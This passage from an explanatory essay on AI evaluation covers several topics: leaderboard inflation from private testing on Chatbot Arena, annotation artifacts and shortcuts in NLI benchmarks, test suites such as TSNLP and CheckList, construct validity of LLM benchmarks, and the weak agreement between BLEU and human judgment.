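To see whether the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. With no arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against a version of Llama. When arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain seems to have been specific to arena-style requests. Arena fairly pointed out that the comparisons used 500 fixed requests and an LLM judge instead of human voters. Rankings on those requests usually agree closely with the arena's, but training on arena data might raise a model's win rate more with the LLM judge than with human voters.

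### Why the best of many scores is too high

The argument over private testing is partly statistical. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Each copy gets a limited number of votes, so its measured score is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points. The ten scores might be:

1,193, 1,207, 1,188, 1,214, 1,201, 1,196, 1,209, 1,183, 1,204, 1,205

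The scores average exactly 1,200, but the company publishes 1,214. A competitor submits a slightly better model once and gets its true score of 1,207, so the better model ranks below the worse one.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average result of this strategy is as follows:

| Copies tested | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
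| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

The first few copies help most. The gain is also proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so it would double if the standard deviation were 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real arena twice, under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. This is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the higher score. Few users would notice a 17-point lead, which means winning only about 52% of votes, but it was enough to put four other models between the two copies on the leaderboard.

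The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Using the table's arithmetic, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions would need a standard deviation of about 65, while 11 points from 50 would need only about 5. Arena objected that the spread in the original simulation was arbitrary.

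The right spread of scores depends on whether the company is testing identical copies of a model or different versions. Identical copies differ in score only by luck, and a lucky lead tends to shrink as new votes come in. If the published model has gained 15 points by luck and then receives as many new votes as it had before, the expected gain drops to about 7.5 points. Different versions may really differ in quality, and that part of the gain lasts. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, although even these scores' margins of error overlapped a little.

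Arena thinks it is good for companies to use the votes to find their best model. It says that a policy public since March 2024 lets any provider test as many versions as capacity allows. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, so the earlier policy was probably not clear enough. If a company had tested more than 10 models at once, Arena would also mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct for a lucky early score, but the scores of the other versions would stay hidden. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first comments missed this problem. He視 argued that unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well a company builds models, and that the chance to discard them encourages companies to game the system. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score.

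### Can the ranking be right if the scores are wrong?

If every company tested ten versions with the same spread, all the scores would be about 15 points too high, but their order would usually stay the same. Moritz Hardt makes a more general argument in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but thinks they have still worked, because rankings hold up much better than scores.

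His evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers spent years competing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's accuracy on ImageNet does not carry over to other collections, even similar ones, but the ranking of models largely does. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking.

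Hardt does not think that LLM benchmarks can rely on this. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, whereas each LLM learns from its own collection of text. A worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model a little on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. This requires access to the models that companies do not always give.

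Another difficulty is that LLM rankings often combine many tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and the leaderboard orders models by their average rank. A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6, so A leads. Now a weaker model, C, joins. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, but on the other two it finishes between B and A:

| | Three tasks | Two tasks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
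| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this, but tasks with widely varying scores would then count for more than tasks with similar scores. Hardt compares the problem to designing a voting system, where no method is perfect, and notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top.

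Removing a model can have a similar effect on the arena, because the requests change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a model removed early has been judged only on older requests. Singh and colleagues found that the arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated ranking four models while the task gradually changed, and removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four.

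## Does a test measure the ability it is named after?

Hardt's defence of benchmarks is that better models usually rank above worse ones. This leaves open what they are better at. GLUE, for example, is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but its tasks all involve classifying English sentences or pairs of sentences. Getting from a high GLUE score to a claim about language understanding takes an argument like this:

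1. The model got 90% of the items right.
2. "Language understanding" has a clear enough meaning to test.
3. The items are a fair sample of what it involves.
4. A model cannot get them right without it.
5. Therefore the model is good at understanding language.

The score supports only the first premise. The next three need separate evidence, and construct validity is the question of whether they hold. A benchmark can fail because nobody has defined the ability, because the items cover it badly, or because a model can solve the items without using it. Researchers worked on coverage first.

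### Test suites

A test suite checks whether a program can handle English grammar by testing each construction with sentences that people have written for the purpose and sorted by phenomenon. The best-known early suite, Hewlett-Packard's *HP - NL Test Suite* (Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues, 1987), has hundreds of short sentences about one imaginary office. In these sentences, for example, Abrams hires Browne, shows Browne an office and manages more programmers than Browne does. The vocabulary is small, so a failure is more likely to come from the grammar than from an unknown word.

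Many of the test sentences are deliberately ungrammatical, because otherwise a parser could get a perfect score by accepting everything. A parser should accept "A manager works" and reject "A manager work". *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) gives the example of a parser that accepts only 59% of the correct sentences testing agreement, but also 14% of the incorrect ones.

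Read and colleagues, who were collecting difficult examples at the University of California, Los Angeles, found the Hewlett-Packard suite too narrow. It covered only syntax, and its categories came from a linguistic theory that users did not share. When a program failed an item, the reason was often unclear without looking at the code. The group's own "sourcebook" gave each example a topic, a discussion of the difficulty and a reference. One entry compares "I want to meet the chairman of Chrysler" with "I want to be the chairman of Chrysler". "The chairman" refers to a particular man in the first sentence and to the job in the second. Other entries dealt with irony or with working out a user's goals in a dialogue. The group did not expect to judge any system by one number or even a few.

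The European Commission funded a much larger suite, TSNLP, between 1993 and 1996. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues explain in *TSNLP* that most earlier suites were hard to reuse because people had written them for one system or simply listed interesting examples. TSNLP was a database with about 5,000 items each for English, French and German. Its builders varied one feature at a time and made ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words. "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". Every item had labels, so a developer could find all the grammatical sentences that tested agreement and had a pronoun as subject.

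Oepen and Flickinger (1998), in *Towards Systematic Grammar Profiling*, ran the English items through a large computer grammar, which covered 1,175 of the 1,538 correct sentences (76.4%). The breakdown was more useful to the developers because it showed that coverage was 96.0% for basic sentence types but only 53.5% for passives. Palmer and Finin had found this kind of detail missing from task scores.

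### Why suites seldom became the main test

A test suite does not show how often each construction occurs in real text. A parser that fails on half of all passives may be fine for text messages but poor for scientific papers, where passives are common. Lehmann and colleagues left for future work the task of linking their test items to real text to find out how frequent and relevant the items were.

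Test suites also work better for some parts of language than others. Balkan (1994) thought that they worked well for syntax, where the range of phenomena was fairly well understood. Meaning is harder to test this way because it often depends on context. To test whether a program can identify what "it" refers to, an evaluator usually needs several consecutive sentences, which ordinary text already supplies.

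Test suites can also take a lot of work to use. Before running TSNLP, the grammar's developers had to make sure its dictionary included the suite's roughly 580 word forms. Because the vocabulary is small, a program that handles a single word badly can fail many items.

Finally, suites do not naturally produce a ranking. A report from Rome Laboratory, a US Air Force research centre, describes another suite of the period, which had over 350 items and produced a descriptive profile of each system. A profile helps a developer, but a funder would probably prefer one score per system. Antoine observes that even now nobody seems to care how a model ranks on BLiMP, a grammar suite from 2020.

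The old test suites survived among people who wrote grammars. When a researcher asked a mailing list for the Hewlett-Packard sentences, Oepen (2008) replied in *Copy of the Hewlett-Packard test suite?* that Flickinger was still maintaining them.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed testing by phenomenon again, under the name CheckList. They took the idea from software engineering and cited none of the suites above, so this looks like rediscovery. A tester lists the capabilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. Here are examples for a program that rates how positive a tweet is:

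| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple items with known answers | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should not change the rating |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive |

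CheckList also makes test items much less work to write. A template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces "I didn't love the food" and many other sentences. Three negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns give 600 sentences.

The tests exposed basic faults in commercial products. Google's program failed 54.2% of items like "The food is not poor". The programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed at least 90% of items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT failed 84.8% of these, although it was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. The benchmark sentences probably held other clues to the writer's opinion.

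Some failures were less damning. BERT failed 98.4% of items like "This aircraft is not private", which should be classified as neutral, but it had been trained only on positive and negative examples.

To see whether CheckList helped testers, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those given a list of capabilities to test found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the list.

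Five years later, *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) again recommended small test suites, this time to supplement LLM benchmarks by checking whether a model works for a particular use.

### Right answers without the question

Good coverage is not enough if a model can find the answers without the ability in question. The clearest case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build a dataset called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption, the premise, and asked them to write three hypotheses about it. The instructions gave this example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

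- Entailment, which is definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, which might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction, which is definitely not true: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

In natural language inference, a model sees a premise and a hypothesis and has to choose the right label. Without the premise, it should do little better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On the main test set of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

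The classifier was using annotation artifacts, accidental patterns the workers had left in the data. Workers could easily contradict a caption by writing that nobody was doing what it described, or write a neutral hypothesis by adding a reason, which also made it longer. For entailments, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some may have been copying the instructions, since "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

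The researchers found these words by calculating how much more often each word appears with a label than it would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose there are 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and "nobody" appears in 30 of them, 27 of which are contradictions. The fraction is 0.009 / (0.01 × 0.333), or 2.7, and its natural logarithm, the word's score, is about 1. A word unrelated to the label would score 0. A classifier that predicts "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears will be right nine times out of ten. Few hypotheses contain any one of these words, but there are many such words.

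Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. Three leading models of the time had these scores on SNLI:

| Model | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The drop of about 20 points on the hard items suggests that the full scores overstated the models' ability. But the hypothesis-only classifier got every hard item wrong by definition, so a model that got 72.7% of them right was presumably making some use of the premise.

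The problem went beyond these two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting the easy items from a natural language inference dataset does not solve the problem of words that hint at the correct label. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining items with that word will all be entailments or neutral, so "no" becomes a clue to those labels instead. Some of the easy items also test real knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals.

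### Harder tests, and shortcuts in multiple choice

Another response was to build challenge sets, collections of items on which a suspected shortcut should fail. In 2017 Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, and the scores of the best question-answering models fell sharply. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses designed to fool strong models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. RoBERTa, trained on this data, got only 43.3% in the second round and 43.0% in the third. A version given only the hypotheses got 42.6% and 41.5%, so the premises hardly helped. The same training gave RoBERTa about 86% on MultiNLI, so the training data does not explain the low scores.

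Some artifacts seem to have survived here too. Guessing among three labels would get about a third of the items right, but the version without premises got 51.0% in the first round. Gevers and colleagues also point out that items chosen because one model fails on them may not be typical of the task. A low score on such a set is good evidence of a weakness, but not of how often the weakness matters.

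Multiple-choice questions, which many LLM benchmarks use, allow a similar shortcut. If A is the right answer more often than B, C or D, a model can raise its score by favouring A. Gevers and colleagues cite one experiment in which changing the order of the options lowered performance by as much as 85%, and another in which small changes to MMLU moved models up or down by eight places in the ranking.

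Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions and picks A for the rest. If A is correct for 20 of those, it scores 70%. An evaluator can run each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. The score then falls to 50%, the share of questions the model can solve.

### What is the ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that benchmarks of "general" ability are flawed because a finite collection cannot represent everything. They compared these benchmarks to the museum in the children's book that inspired the paper's title. In the book, Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

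They also give more specific evidence about GLUE. Its creators didn't start from a theory of what understanding involves. They chose the tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues and ruled some out for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. The benchmark was only in English and largely neglected how meaning depends on the situation. It also mixed knowledge of language, which carries over from one subject to another, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. Nevertheless, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, the company called it an important milestone toward general AI.

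Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated setting, rather than a bigger general benchmark. For broader questions, they wanted other methods, including test suites, error analysis and removing parts of a system to see what changes. Every test is finite, but a finite test can still be informative. A driving test does not cover every road, for example, but examiners can explain which skills it samples and why, which nobody had done for GLUE.

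### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how common such problems were. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched their titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. An LLM screened these down to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Among other things, they found:

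| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Takes all its items from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

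Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% measured something whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted.

These figures are approximate. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement between reviewers was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. It mostly recorded what papers reported, so a benchmark might be valid even if its paper never discussed validity.

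Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations:

- Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
- Control for other skills that affect the score.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
- Check for contamination and keep some items private.
- Compare models with statistical methods.
- Study the errors that models make.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

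Choosing representative test items can be harder than it looks. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those questions may not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

They also applied the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. But a model can fail a problem because it misread the text or made an arithmetic error. To remove the arithmetic, they suggested letting the model answer with an expression, such as 3 × 14 + 7, for the scoring program to calculate. They were less sure what GSM8K shows about "logical reasoning" in general.

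### Borrowing from social science

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Wallach and colleagues (cited by Antoine) argued in 2025 that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of this kind. The first step is to separate the construct, such as reasoning, from the scores that are supposed to indicate it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this separation to LLMs.

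Researchers can disagree about what a concept such as inference covers, or agree on that and still disagree about whether a dataset or metric captures it. MultiNLI's creators found SNLI's photo captions too narrow because they thought inference should involve many kinds of text. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) calls this a disagreement about the concept. In a survey of 46 NLP practitioners, mostly academic researchers, respondents rated natural language inference the least clearly defined of eight tasks, with an average of 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.26 for machine translation.

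Measurement theory also suggests two checks on the scores. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should give similar results, which is convergent validity. They should agree less with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. Suppose that, across many models, scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate at 0.9 with scores on another, but also at 0.9 with scores on a geography quiz. The mathematics benchmarks may then be measuring something broader, such as model size.

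There is less agreement about what validity itself requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three theories:

- Borsboom's causal theory requires that the ability exists in the model and causes its scores. Freiesleben considers this hard to show, because researchers who look inside LLMs have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition.
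- Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies what people conclude from a score and how they use it. Freiesleben thinks this gives too little help in saying what reasoning is.
- Cronbach and Meehl, writing in 1955, define an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a map of how it should relate to other abilities and to observable tasks.

Freiesleben prefers the network, and wants researchers to draw it before they write any questions. In one well-supported theory of human abilities, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving logic puzzles and planning. It should also correlate with other broad abilities, such as working memory. A benchmark with only number sequences would cover too little of this network to be called a reasoning benchmark. The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently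 in LLMs. Researchers can test this, because giving fifty tests to one model is much easier than giving them to one person.

### Can a flawed test still be useful?

A benchmark can be useful without perfect construct validity. Antoine thinks the field relies too much on scores, but still credits them with letting researchers track progress and choose between methods. The SNLI results support this. Artifacts inflated all three models' scores, but DIIN came first, ESIM second and DAM third on both the full test and the hard items, so a researcher choosing among them by their full-test scores would still have picked the best one.

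A model's rank on a benchmark does not show what the model is good at. BERT and RoBERTa had almost the same accuracy on the duplicate-question benchmark, 91.1% and 91.3%. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the models could tell "before" from "after", as in "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?", BERT failed 98.0% of the items and RoBERTa failed 34.4%.

Critics can also understate what models can do. Samuel Bowman, who had helped both to create SNLI and to expose its artifacts, warned researchers against this in 2022. One of his examples was Jia and Liang's experiment with distracting sentences, which later papers cited as evidence about language models in general, although it had tested the systems of 2017. Bowman worried that such understatement would leave people unprepared for the effects of more capable systems.

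A low score, like a high one, may not reflect the ability a test is named after. In Bean and colleagues' review, 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as JSON. A model that solves a problem but leaves out a bracket can get zero, the same score as a model that could not solve it.

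## Do automatic scores agree with human judgment?

A person marking that answer would see that the model had solved the problem and only left out a bracket. Researchers use scoring programs anyway, because people are slow and expensive. In 2002 a human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months. An automatic metric can replace human judges if its scores agree with theirs, so researchers who propose a new metric usually offer some evidence of agreement. Critics then look for cases where the scores disagree.

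### Matching brackets

PARSEVAL, a metric from 1991, scores parsers. A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, which linguists write as brackets. The scoring program compares them with the brackets in a treebank, where people have marked the correct structure, and calculates precision and recall. It also counts crossing brackets, which are phrases that partly overlap a phrase in the treebank. Suppose that in "She saw the man with the telescope", the treebank says that she was the one using the telescope, but the parser gives it to the man:

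Treebank: [She [saw [the man] [with [the telescope]]]]

Parser: [She [saw [[the man] [with [the telescope]]]]]

The parser finds all five correct brackets and adds one incorrect bracket. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 83% and it has no crossing brackets, but it is wrong about who had the telescope.

Critics also noted that a parser can avoid crossing brackets by producing very few, since a single bracket around the whole sentence cannot cross anything. They added that treebanks contain arbitrary choices where the right structure was unclear, and a parser loses points for choosing differently. Carroll, Briscoe and Sanfilippo, in *Parser Evaluation*, proposed scoring grammatical relations instead, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. In the example, linking "with the telescope" to "man" instead of "saw" would count as a wrong relation.

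### How BLEU works

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, compares a program's translation with one or more references, which are translations by people. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, describe the calculation:

1. Count how many of the translation's words also appear in a reference, and divide by the number of words in the translation. Do the same for sequences of two, three and four words. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄.
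2. Limit repetition. A word counts only as often as it appears in any one reference. If that is twice for "the", a translation consisting of "the" seven times has a precision of 2/7.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP, because otherwise a two-word fragment could get a perfect score.

The formula is

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ log p₁ + ¼ log p₂ + ¼ log p₃ + ¼ log p₄)

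where BP is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is not. Here c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length.

Suppose the reference is "the committee did not approve the budget", and two systems translate the same sentence. To keep the example short, it uses only single words and word pairs:

| Translation | Words matched | Word pairs matched | Score |
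|---|---|---|---|
| The committee did approve the budget | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.76 |
| The panel rejected the spending plan | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Both translations have six words and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/6), or 0.85. The first translation scores 0.85 × √(1 × 0.8) = 0.76, although it means the opposite of the reference. The second has the right meaning but scores zero.

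With the full formula both would score zero, because neither shares a sequence of four words with the reference. This rarely happens, since BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the precisions. Papineni and colleagues did not expect BLEU to be accurate for single sentences. They pointed out that a system would lose points for "East Asian economy" if all the references had "economy of East Asia", but thought such differences in wording would cancel out in comparisons between systems.

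### System-level and sentence-level agreement

Researchers usually measure how well automatic scores agree with human ratings by a correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Researchers can calculate it at the system level, comparing each system's overall metric score with its average human rating, or at the sentence level, comparing the scores of individual sentences.

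The system-level correlation can be high even when the sentence-level one is low. Suppose that people rate translations out of 100, that quality varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 10, and that the metric's errors are random with a standard deviation of 20. The sentence-level correlation is

10 / √(10² + 20²) = 0.45

Over 500 sentences most of the error cancels, so a system's average is typically off by only 20 / √500, or 0.9 points. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 5, the system-level correlation is

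5 / √(5² + 0.9²) = 0.98

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found that the automatic metrics it tested on text-generation systems only weakly reflected people's judgments of individual outputs but seemed reliable at the system level.

The first evidence for BLEU was also at system level. Papineni and colleagues compared five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial programs and two by human translators, one of whom was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Ten English speakers and ten Chinese speakers living in the United States rated a sample of the sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

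Five points are very few for a correlation, and even the weaker human translator scored twice as high as the best program. A metric could therefore correlate well just by separating the human translators from the programs. But BLEU also ranked the three programs in the same order as the judges did, including two with very similar scores.

### When the errors do not cancel

Averaging removes only random errors. If a metric scores every sentence from one system ten points too low, that system's average will also be ten points too low, however many sentences are scored.

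In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that BLEU had errors of this kind. They first showed how little it constrains word order. If a translation is cut between any two neighbouring words that do not match a pair in the reference, the pieces can be rearranged without lowering the score. A translation with k words and b matching pairs has (k − b)! such arrangements. If "did approve" is the only unmatched pair in "The committee did approve the budget", there are two arrangements, and "approve the budget the committee did" gets the same score as the original. A real 18-word translation with ten matching pairs had 40,320 arrangements.

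In a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic translation, people ranked one of the seven entries first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. They correctly wrote that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference, but their wording did not match the "would boycott" in a reference translation.

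R² (the square of the correlation) between BLEU and the ratings for meaning was 0.14 across all seven entries and 0.87 without the edited entry. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same translated texts, and most of their builders had tuned them for high BLEU scores.

An entry with human help is arguably not a fair test of a metric for machine translation, but a second experiment avoided this problem by comparing Systran, a rule-based program, with a statistical system whose BLEU score was slightly higher. The researchers had trained the statistical system on only 1/64 of their data to bring its score down close to Systran's. Three judges rated the translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

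Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but advised against using it to compare very different ones. They also thought some ideas that had failed to raise BLEU, such as using more grammar, might deserve another look.

### Clear forecasts and accurate forecasts

Some researchers used BLEU to score text that was not a translation. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, tested whether this made sense for programs that write wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In the second of their two experiments, 14 people with experience of reading such forecasts rated texts from six programs and from human forecasters. The raters saw the weather data and scored clarity and accuracy separately. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts.

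| Metric | Correlation with clarity | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| NIST, a version of BLEU that gives rare sequences more weight | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs | 0.40 | −0.38 |

The program rated highest for both clarity and accuracy came fifth out of seven on BLEU. Only NIST's correlation with clarity was statistically significant. Seven sources of text are too few for the negative correlations with accuracy to show that a higher BLEU score means a less accurate forecast, but the results give no reason to trust any of these metrics as a measure of accuracy.

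BLEU's correlation with clarity rose to 0.86 when Reiter and Belz compared only texts that reported the same facts, so it may be somewhat useful for judging wording when the content is fixed.

They also noted that a reference shows what a writer did, whereas a rating shows what a reader thinks of the result. The choice of references can greatly affect the scores. In the first experiment, the meteorologists created the references by rewriting the original human forecasts. The originals then scored 0.95 on BLEU and the next highest-scoring texts 0.69, although expert readers had ranked the originals third.

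### How one bad system can make a metric look good

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human judgments from 34 papers. It judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood instead of waiting to see who survives. Such a substitute needs a correlation of at least 0.70, and preferably 0.85, with the real outcome. BLEU mostly met this standard for whole translation systems, but not for individual translations or other kinds of generated text.

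Even for whole translation systems, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied widely between years. At one annual evaluation of news translation, the correlation for German to English was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU for quick checks, but that a paper should not rely on it as the main evidence that a method works.

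Even the high correlations may be misleading, because one very bad system can produce them. Consider five systems:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 71 | 32 |
| C | 72 | 32 |
| D | 73 | 30 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

The correlation across all five systems is 0.99. Without E it is exactly 0, so the metric can be used to identify a terrible system but not to tell which of the other four is best.

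Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 round of the same annual evaluation. They measured how far each system's human score, s, was from the median, using a scale that a few extreme systems cannot distort:

MAD = 1.483 × median of |s − median(s)|

They removed any system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. In the example above, the median rating is 71 and the MAD is 1.483, so E is almost 21 MADs away and no other system is more than 1.4. The real data for English to German had 22 systems, two of them outliers:

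| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF, which compares sequences of letters | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1, which uses BERT to compare meaning with the reference | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2, which compares meaning with the original sentence | 0.92 | −0.01 |

When outliers are included, BLEU looks almost as good as YiSi-1, and even YiSi-2 seems useful. Removing outliers does not always lower a metric's correlation with human judgment. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Most metrics had scored the outlier in that language pair too high, which is a real mistake, so it makes sense to report correlations both with and without outliers.

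Mathur and colleagues also questioned the evidence that metrics fail on the best systems. That evidence came from an earlier analysis, in which correlations with human judgment often fell when only the top few systems were included. But a correlation across four systems is very unstable. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems in second to fifth place and −1 for the top four.

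Researchers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also compared systems in pairs. Papers typically reported gains of one or two BLEU points (on a scale of 0 to 100), but gains of that size matched an improvement in human judgments only about half the time. Even at differences of three to five points, people judged about a quarter of the pairs similar in quality. The newer metrics made fewer mistakes, but over half of each metric's mistakes were common to all five metrics compared, so agreement between several metrics is weaker evidence than it seems.

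### Why researchers kept using BLEU

These criticisms had little effect on what translation researchers did. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino read 769 papers that compared translation systems, published at the field's main conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these papers, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% used BLEU with no other metric or human judges. In 2019 and 2020, the share using BLEU alone was 82.1%.

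Researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade, with evidence that they agreed with human judgment better than BLEU did. But 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at those conferences, and only chrF and RIBES appeared in more than two such papers.

Automatic metrics can disagree about which system is best. In a 2020 evaluation of Japanese-to-English translation, the NiuTrans system beat Tohoku University's by 26.6 to 25.5 on BLEU. Tohoku's system scored slightly higher on chrF, by 0.536 to 0.535, and human judges also ranked it first. A paper that reported only BLEU would have named the wrong winner, and many researchers would have considered the 1.1-point lead convincing.

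One bad sentence can also sharply lower the BLEU score of a whole test set. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of the Tohoku output with a single word repeated 10,000 times. Because BLEU divides by the total number of words, the score fell from 25.5 to 18.7. The chrF score fell much less, from 0.536 to 0.503.

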